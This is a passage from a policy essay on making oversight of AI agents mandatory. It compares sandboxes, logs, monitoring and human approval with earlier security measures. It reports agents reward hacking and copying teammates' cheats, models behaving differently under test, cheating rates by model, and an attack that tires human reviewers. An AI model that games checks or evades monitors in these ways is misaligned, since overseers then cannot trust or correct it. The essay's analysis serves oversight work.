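Companies are also trying to ask users for approval less often. Bengio and colleagues report that Microsoft, in a submission to NIST, argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. This would interrupt users less, but an action that looks routine can still matter, as it did when Muse gave out Matt Robb's address.

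### Nobody can see whether a reviewer was thinking

Anyone can check in seconds whether a website uses TLS. Human oversight of an agent is harder to verify, because a log of approvals can show that an employee clicked "yes" at 10:42 but not whether the employee considered the request.

Even close observation of people overseeing an agent doesn't show whether their oversight works. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their participants' eye movements, heart rates and typing. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, people did at least one check beyond the compulsory test, yet they failed to fix the defect in 43. Many of the checks were too general. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge could be relied on to reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal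 refund would have revealed it, because the total should have been zero.

An auditor who counted checks would have judged almost all these participants diligent. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate those who fixed the defect from those who missed it. Time spent and long pauses in typing were better signs, but employees also stop typing when they step away from their desks.

There may be no single correct answer about whether an agent's action is safe. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. The cautious one called 45 safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. AI personas are a rough substitute for people, but human reviewers with different attitudes to risk would presumably disagree too. When a browser checks a certificate, by contrast, the signature is either valid or not.

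Other parts of agent oversight are much easier to check. An inspector could try to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox, confirm that each agent has its own identity, and use an agent's account to try to delete a log entry. As with most of the federal zero trust requirements, somebody inside the organisation would have to run these tests or let the inspector in.

A company could also test human approval to some extent by slipping fake dangerous requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and counting how many its reviewers refuse. This would measure how well reviewers perform on average, but it could not show whether anyone had thought about a particular request.

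### The agent may work against its own limits

TLS protects a connection from outsiders. Agent oversight may also have to restrain the agent itself, which might look for a way around its limits or describe a harmful action in harmless terms. This is a smaller change for isolation than for review, because cloud companies already design their sandboxes for hostile code, while human and automated reviewers depend partly on what the agent tells them.

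An outside attacker can also exploit a tired reviewer. Turan simulated an attack in which harmless requests come before a malicious one. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for approval to a reviewer who could handle 25 requests, the malicious action had a 40% chance of approval after 50 harmless ones. A system that sent only 26% of routine actions to the same reviewer blocked the attack until the number of harmless actions reached about 100.

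Agents' abilities also change within months. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by a deputy governor of the Bank of England, cites estimates that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months in 2024, compared with every seven months in 2019. At the faster rate, an agent could handle tasks eight times as long by its next annual audit, so last year's test results might be a poor guide to its current abilities.

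*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a UK AI Security Institute report based partly on 25 expert interviews, concludes that current oversight methods largely work but depend on features of today's models that may not last, such as the human-readable text in which many of them reason. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and behaving differently in them, which undermines the evidence that a safeguard works. The experts disagreed about whether watching and blocking an agent's actions would be enough to prevent harm if people could no longer read its reasoning.

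Developers may have to retest an agent's safeguards with every new model, whereas the basic design of TLS has lasted for decades. Encryption has to keep up with stronger attackers too. Chrome, for example, is moving towards encryption that withstands quantum computers.

### How well do people supervise automated systems?

Evidence that people are poor supervisors of algorithms predates AI agents. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies, including laws, bills and official guidance. Some restricted decisions made entirely by computer, some left the final decision to an official's discretion, and others called for "meaningful" human oversight. All of them assumed that people could correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green found that most research contradicted this assumption.

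Police in London believed matches from a face-recognition system about three times as often as the matches were right. American judges did overrule algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, but often in ways that kept too many people in jail. The remedies policymakers favour did little in the studies Green cites. Explaining an algorithm's advice sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine, persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check.

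Green was writing about algorithms that help make decisions about people, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. It should be easier to see that an agent is about to delete a database, but recent experiments suggest that people still miss a lot. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants who had missed a hidden defect were usually sure of their work, with 34 of the 43 confidence ratings at four or five out of five. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort.

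Supervising agents may also erode the skills that supervision requires. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who hand over more work lose the practice they need to spot mistakes. They propose that employers rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them work that maintains their skills. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, so the size of the effect on people who supervise agents is still uncertain.

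Some results are more encouraging. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) cites a study of more than 32,000 medical scans in which radiologists overruled an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. This shows that experts can overrule a machine well, but not how many of its errors they miss. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study improved after seeing their first-round results, fixing 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Human review therefore seems most promising where experts have few cases, enough time and regular feedback. A programmer who gets hundreds of prompts a day may have the expertise but lacks the other conditions.

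Financial regulators have reached a similar view. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that firms told the Bank of England in February 2026 that the "human-in-the-loop" model was breaking down. In May, executives at the Bank and the FSB expressed the doubts that Alexander reported, and in June Breeden said that relying on a person to check every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic".

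Human review is becoming American policymakers' standard answer to the risks of AI in government, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

### The danger of requiring a measure too early

A law that required human approval of every risky action could, like forced password changes, be easy to audit but do little for security. A company could prove compliance with a log of approvals, even if nobody had read the requests.

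Such a law might do harm as well as waste time. Green warns that a human reviewer gives officials false confidence, so they adopt systems they would otherwise consider too risky. The reviewer also takes the blame when something goes wrong, although the people who chose the system and set the workload had more control over the outcome. In the company with 500 requests a day, the employee who approved request 430 would be easier to blame than the manager who assigned one person to the job.

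A mandate could also prevent improvement. If a law had required manual approval in coding agents in early 2026, Anthropic could not have made automated review the default that August, despite the favourable test results.

Green proposes requiring evidence first. A government agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing and show that any human oversight it proposed worked, and the public would have to review and approve the plan. This would suit a court considering a risk-scoring tool, but it would be very slow for agents that change every few weeks, and it would leave people unprotected until the proof arrived. Some measures need such evidence less than others. Engineers already have long experience with sandboxes and separate identities, so requiring those would be less risky than requiring human approval.

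### Which parts most resemble the earlier measures?

The table ranks the six parts of agent oversight from most to least like the earlier cases. The order is a judgement, and the middle rows could change places.

| Part | Closest earlier case | What is similar | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Containers and micro-virtual machines | The technology is largely the same, and testers can try to break out | The agent inside may be unusually good at finding flaws |
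| Activity logs | Certificate Transparency | Recording is automatic and reveals problems afterwards | Most logs are private, and an agent may try to alter them |
| Limited permissions | Least privilege in the cloud | The same access systems apply, and vendors don't know what each customer needs | An agent's job can change with every instruction |
| Means to stop | Cancelling a certificate or access key | One action should cut off access, and anyone with access can test it | Somebody has to notice the problem in time |
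| Automated monitoring | The policy engine in a zero trust network | Software checks requests without a person | The verdict comes from a model that can misjudge or be fooled |
| Human approval | Browser warnings | People stop reading warnings that appear too often | Chrome's median user sees less than one warning a week, while an agent may ask dozens of times a day |

Limiting an agent's permissions closely resembles least privilege, but it may not spread easily. Cloud companies have mostly left least privilege to their customers, and agents make the underlying problem harder.

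Stop controls are easy to test but can still fail in use. A test of the stop button checks only whether pressing it restores control. It doesn't cover the two other failures that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) identifies: errors that nobody notices and errors that people notice too late to prevent.

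## What could make agent oversight mandatory before a more damaging incident?

Serious incidents can lead to the adoption of security measures, but Docker's filter and free web certificates spread without one. Six other forces could also spread agent oversight: vendors that agents depend on, falling costs, government purchasing, liability and insurance, sector supervisors, and public measurement. They are at very different stages, and none is likely to deliver all six parts of oversight.

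### Vendors that agents depend on

Google could make bulk senders authenticate their email because those senders needed to reach Gmail users. Agents also depend on other companies for a model, a computer to run on, and access to email, files and shops. Any company that supplies one of these could refuse agents that lack their own identity, a log or a sandbox.

Many agents reach outside tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a shared set of rules for finding and using them. Developers download MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). If the furniture company connects its email agent to a calendar, the agent's software gets a list of available actions from the calendar's MCP server and then requests one, such as creating an appointment.

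When MCP launched in November 2024, each developer decided how a server should check who was calling. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) describes the later changes. In March 2025 the protocol added a framework based on OAuth. In June 2025 a new rule tied each access token to one server, so that a malicious server could not collect a token meant for another server, such as a calendar. The July 2026 version required the agent's software to check which login server had answered it.

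All these rules apply only to developers who choose to check callers, because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still lists authorization as optional. A server that lets anyone in complies with the protocol. Dhamsania also cites a comparison of US National Security Agency guidance with a list of ten leading MCP risks. In that comparison, eight of the ten risks, including identity and the scope of permissions, concern infrastructure on which the protocol sets no limits. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July version shifts more of the enforcement to each operator.

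MCP's maintainers now have a way to tighten the rules gradually. The July version introduced a formal policy for retiring old features, which Model Context Protocol (2026) presents as a way to change the protocol without breaking what people have built. According to Kale, the policy gives 12 months' notice. The maintainers could use it to phase out connections that don't require a login, much as Chrome gradually discouraged HTTP. But they benefit from having as many tools as possible on MCP, and a strict rule would exclude some.

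The services behind the servers have a stronger motive. A bank, for example, has to deal with the loss if an unidentified agent misuses a customer's account. Microsoft already advises companies that offer MCP servers to customers to put a gateway in front of those servers and reject any request without a valid token for that service.

A model provider has less to gain from strictness, because a customer it turns away can go to a rival or download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. No model provider can refuse service to an agent that runs this way, but the agent still needs the calendar, so the calendar service's rules apply to it. Rules set by the services that agents use are therefore harder to get round than rules set by model providers.

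A strict service can check an agent's token, but it can't check whether the agent runs in a sandbox or whether anyone reads its logs. An agent that controls a browser may sign in with its user's password and pass for the user. Identity checks also offer little protection against a genuine server that an attacker has taken over. Palo Alto Networks' researchers, whom Dhamsania cites, connected five MCP servers to one agent and found that 78.3% of attacks succeeded.

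Some agents hardly need outside services. A coding agent can delete everything on a laptop without them, so operating system makers would have to confine it. Codex already uses operating system features for its sandbox. Making a sandbox mandatory for every agent would be harder, because the operating system would need to distinguish agents from other programs that run commands, and a mistake would break ordinary software.

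### Cheaper review and isolation

Browsers could press every website to encrypt once certificates were free and automatic. Isolation for agents is nearly free and automatic too, since several services include it. Automated review is getting there now that Anthropic no longer charges individuals and small teams for it, but the cost still seems noticeable at large scale, judging by OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring its research agents.

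Even if a cheap reviewer blocks a bad action, that may not be enough to prevent harm when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and some teammates had cheated by passing an automatic check without doing the task properly. Of the agents that saw a cheat the check had accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

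Some of this cheating was probably not imitation, because in one experiment a third of the agents cheated with no example to copy. The tasks also offered an easy way to cheat, which most office work may not. Still, the result suggests a gap in products that review one action at a time. If the furniture company's reviewer rejects a bad piece of code but leaves it where other agents can read it, another agent may try the same trick.

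The UK's AI Security Institute found that the easiest check, asking an agent whether it broke any rules, is unreliable. Models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable too. It plants detectable opportunities to cheat in the test tasks, so that ordinary software can count how often an agent takes them. A company could use similar tasks to measure how often its reviewer misses cheating, but only for the kinds of cheating that someone thought to plant.

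Falling costs could make isolation, logs and automated monitoring normal, but human approval won't become normal this way because reviewers' time isn't getting cheaper.

### Government purchasing

The 2021 zero trust order made a voluntary NIST document mandatory for agencies. A purchasing rule could do something similar for agent oversight, including at software companies that no AI law covers. The rule would need a finished standard, an agency willing to check compliance, and enough political support to survive a change of policy.

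None of these is in place. NIST is still working on agent identity, and the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would require federal contractors to follow NIST's standards, has not passed. The White House could impose a rule without Congress, but a later memo could undo it, as happened with the security form for software suppliers.

The standard would also have to be public, because suppliers can't build to a standard they can't read, and outsiders can't check whether a product meets it. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI models but decided not to release it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). That framework deals with what models can do, so it isn't a draft of purchasing rules for agents.

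Even a successful rule might apply only to government. Vendors can sell agencies a separate version with stricter settings and leave the defaults unchanged for everyone else. Microsoft already runs a separate cloud for the US government. Logs, separate identities and isolation are the most likely contract terms, because an inspector can test all three.

### Who answers for an agent's actions?

Nobody can sue an AI agent, so someone harmed by one must sue the company that built, supplied or used it. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). To win, the injured person must still show, for example, that the user was careless or the product was defective.

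A separate problem is whether an agreement made by an agent binds its user. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit considers many of the legal questions unsettled, but expects the answer to depend on how much authority the user gave the agent, what the other side could reasonably believe, and which confirmations the product asked for. In Matt Robb's case, Muse agreed a price with a buyer. If Robb had told it to sell the item, the buyer could argue that the deal was binding. There would be much less room for dispute if the product had asked Robb to confirm the sale. Approval steps and logs can therefore be useful as evidence, even where they don't prevent anything.

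The liability of the companies that make the underlying models is even less certain, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the main gaps there. The EU is closing some of them. Its member countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that treat software as a product, so that people can claim for harm from a defect without proving negligence. The rules protect individuals, so the furniture company could not use them if its agent wiped its order book.

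Scholars disagree about how much the law needs to change. Maarten Herbosch thinks existing law on harm needs only targeted refinements, according to a summary of his work in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require traceability, or records of which agent did what and for whom, before a run of accidents forces courts to improvise. The two views are compatible, because existing law works only if the injured person can prove what happened. Of the six parts of oversight, logs are the one liability most clearly supports.

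### Insurers are leaving before they set conditions

Insurers helped spread two-step login because preventing claims saves them money, and they could press for agent oversight for the same reason. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of car insurers, which offer safety training and use devices that record how people drive. To do the same for agents, an insurer has to know which precautions reduce losses and whether customers actually take them.

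So far, many insurers have excluded AI instead. Ordinary business policies used to cover losses involving AI because they did not mention it, which is known as "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with hacking twenty years ago, when insurers found they were paying for losses they had never priced. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines widely enough to include a system that writes text or code. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower versions, one for harms such as libel and one for injury and damage from a company's products and finished work.

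Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers have asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *The Coverage Gap*, a newsletter article on AI insurance, reports that W.R. Berkley proposed wording that would exclude "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked for permission but said it had no immediate plans to use it.

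An exclusion is a poor substitute for a condition. Suppose the furniture company's agent writes assembly instructions with a dangerous mistake, and a bookcase falls on a customer. A policy with the broad exclusion would probably pay nothing, whether or not an employee had checked the instructions. The company would then bear the loss itself, which gives it a reason to be careful only if it knows about the exclusion. Erin Kenneally, an insurance specialist whom Hinton interviewed for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026), believes many companies are unaware of such exclusions.

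Insurance against cyberattacks has changed less. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that most of these insurers were clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions. Their difficulty is that they usually write policies with an attacker in mind. If a company gives an agent access to its network to fix security flaws, and the agent exploits one and exposes customers' data, there is no attacker and perhaps no unauthorised access. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber loss.

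Insurers also worry that one popular model could cause losses at many customers at once, and they have few past claims to base prices on. Kenneally says standard cybersecurity controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents, but has a commercial interest in that figure because Kenneally's new company wants to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk. If the figure is even roughly right, insurers can't simply reuse their ransomware questionnaires.

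A few newer companies are trying to tie cover to oversight:

- *Harbor* raised $10 million in October to monitor all the agents a client runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).
- *AIUC* has raised $40 million for a security and reliability standard for agents with insurance behind it, as Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, describes.
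- *Cowbell* launched a separate policy for small firms' liability for AI agents in November, which Rosanes (2026) reported in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*.

Harbor's approach is the most interesting of the three because an insurer that runs the monitoring knows whether it is on. That would avoid the problem Travelers had when a customer overstated its use of two-step login on a form. But all three companies are small, and large insurers may not copy them until they have claims to learn from. Lockton, an insurance broker, has warned that insurers could assess and price agents' transactions differently as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

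Insurance may therefore make oversight mandatory before a very large incident, but probably only after a run of moderate losses from agents. Insurers demanded two-step login after many similarly expensive claims. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants government to help the insurance market develop sooner, mainly because businesses without cover may put off using AI.

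### Supervisors who already have powers

Financial supervisors could already penalise a bank over an unsupervised agent without a new law, as the OCC penalised Capital One over its cloud risks.

Bank supervisors have held back partly because the Financial Stability Board's advice on agents is voluntary and partly because they are unsure what to demand. Given the Bank of England's doubts about human review, they are less likely to require a person to check every action than to ask who is accountable, which transactions need approval, whether the bank can stop an agent and what the logs record.

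This could happen fairly soon in banking and insurance. The furniture company has no such supervisor, so it would benefit only indirectly, if at all. If banks insist on better logs and stop controls, their vendors may build these into the products that everyone buys.

### Can public scores push vendors?

Anyone can follow the spread of HTTPS in published statistics. The nearest equivalent for agents appeared on 1 December 2026, when the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models.

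Cheating here means fooling the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent assigned to free up space in shared storage that deleted a large file another team was still using.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
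| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom models are far too large to be due to chance, but the order among the best models is less certain. Faisal gives Opus 5.5 a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. The two Google models in the table also differ more than most companies do from one another, so knowing which model it is helps a buyer more than knowing which company made it.

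Other tests produce different rankings. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection. The AI Security Institute ran each of several older models 475 times on hacking tasks, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. Anthropic did better than OpenAI on this test, the reverse of Gray Swan's ranking. Neither result refutes the other, because the models, tasks and definitions differ, but a single score cannot show which company's agents are more trustworthy in general.

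Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train models on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair. OpenAI, which has an interest in how others rate it, says that evaluators should explain how they checked for distortions such as refusals. A model that refuses a task can't cheat on it, so refusals could make its score look better. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* shows that it also sells evaluations to AI developers. These commercial ties remain even though Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

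The tracker's main limitation is that Gray Swan's scores show how models behave in tests, not how many customers run agents in a sandbox or with a reviewer switched on. The HTTPS figures showed how many people had the protection. A model that rarely cheats could do more damage with full access to a company's cloud than a model that cheats often could do inside a good sandbox.

Reports from users are closer to real life. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 public complaints about agents and used an AI model to sort them, rating 121 as severe and 1,468 as doing no real damage. But nobody has verified the complaints and, like the earlier collection of reports about mishandled files, they don't show how often agents cause problems.

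Vendors could publish the missing data on how widely agent oversight is used. Anthropic has already disclosed how often Claude Code sessions start with nearly all permission checks off. If every large vendor regularly published such figures, buyers and journalists could track the adoption of oversight much as they tracked that of encryption.

### Would any of this happen without serious harm?

A general legal duty to supervise agents probably won't come until an agent does something terrible, as many people who have watched earlier security failures expect, but they are probably too pessimistic about other kinds of change. Hiscott and colleagues report that members of Congress demanded urgent action after the Hugging Face breach and had passed nothing almost five months later. But most of the defaults in this history came from companies, and purchasing rules and bank supervision don't need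 a new law either.

Competition is a more serious worry. If one vendor's agent stops to ask for approval and a rival's does not, the rival's looks faster, and users have already shown that they will switch prompts off. This pressure works against human approval and tight permissions, which slow people down, much more than against isolation and automated review, which can save users time. Vendors can also act together, as Google and Yahoo did when they announced their bulk email rules at the same time, which left senders little to gain from favouring one over the other.

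Others fear that an early mandate would lock in bad practice, as happened with forced password changes. By July 2026, for example, MCP's maintainers were phasing out a method of registering agents' software that they had supported the year before. A law that had copied the 2025 rules would now require an outdated method. This is a good argument against writing technical details into law, but a weaker one against a rule that specifies results. A requirement that every agent have its own identity, which its owner can cancel immediately, would still have applied after every revision of the protocol.

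The table gives a judgement of each route's prospects over the next two or three years, assuming no disaster. Only vendors, government buyers and supervisors can make a measure strictly mandatory. The other forces can make it a default or make going without it expensive.

| Route | Parts it could plausibly reach | A sign that it is working | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors at control points | Limited permissions; isolation on their own platforms | MCP or a large platform sets a date for refusing agents without their own identity | Good for identity, weak for anything a service cannot see |
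| Falling cost | Isolation, automated monitoring, logs | The cheapest plans include review, and few customers turn it off | Good, and partly here already |
| Government purchasing | Limited permissions, logs, isolation | A supplier loses a federal contract because its agents lack a required control | Uncertain until NIST finishes its work |
| Liability and insurance | Logs, monitoring, approval of costly actions | A large insurer offers a discount for a named control and checks it itself | Slow, and likely to follow a run of moderate losses |
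| Sector supervisors | Logs, stop controls, approval above a set threshold | A supervisor penalises a firm over an unsupervised agent | Good in finance, poor elsewhere |
| Public measurement | Automated monitoring and isolation, through pressure on vendors | Vendors regularly publish how many sessions have each protection on | Weak alone, useful to buyers and insurers |

Several of these routes are held up by the lack of a finished NIST standard for agent identity and logs. With one in place, government buyers could require it in contracts, insurers could make it a condition of cover, and bank supervisors could use it as a benchmark. Today each would have to write its own.
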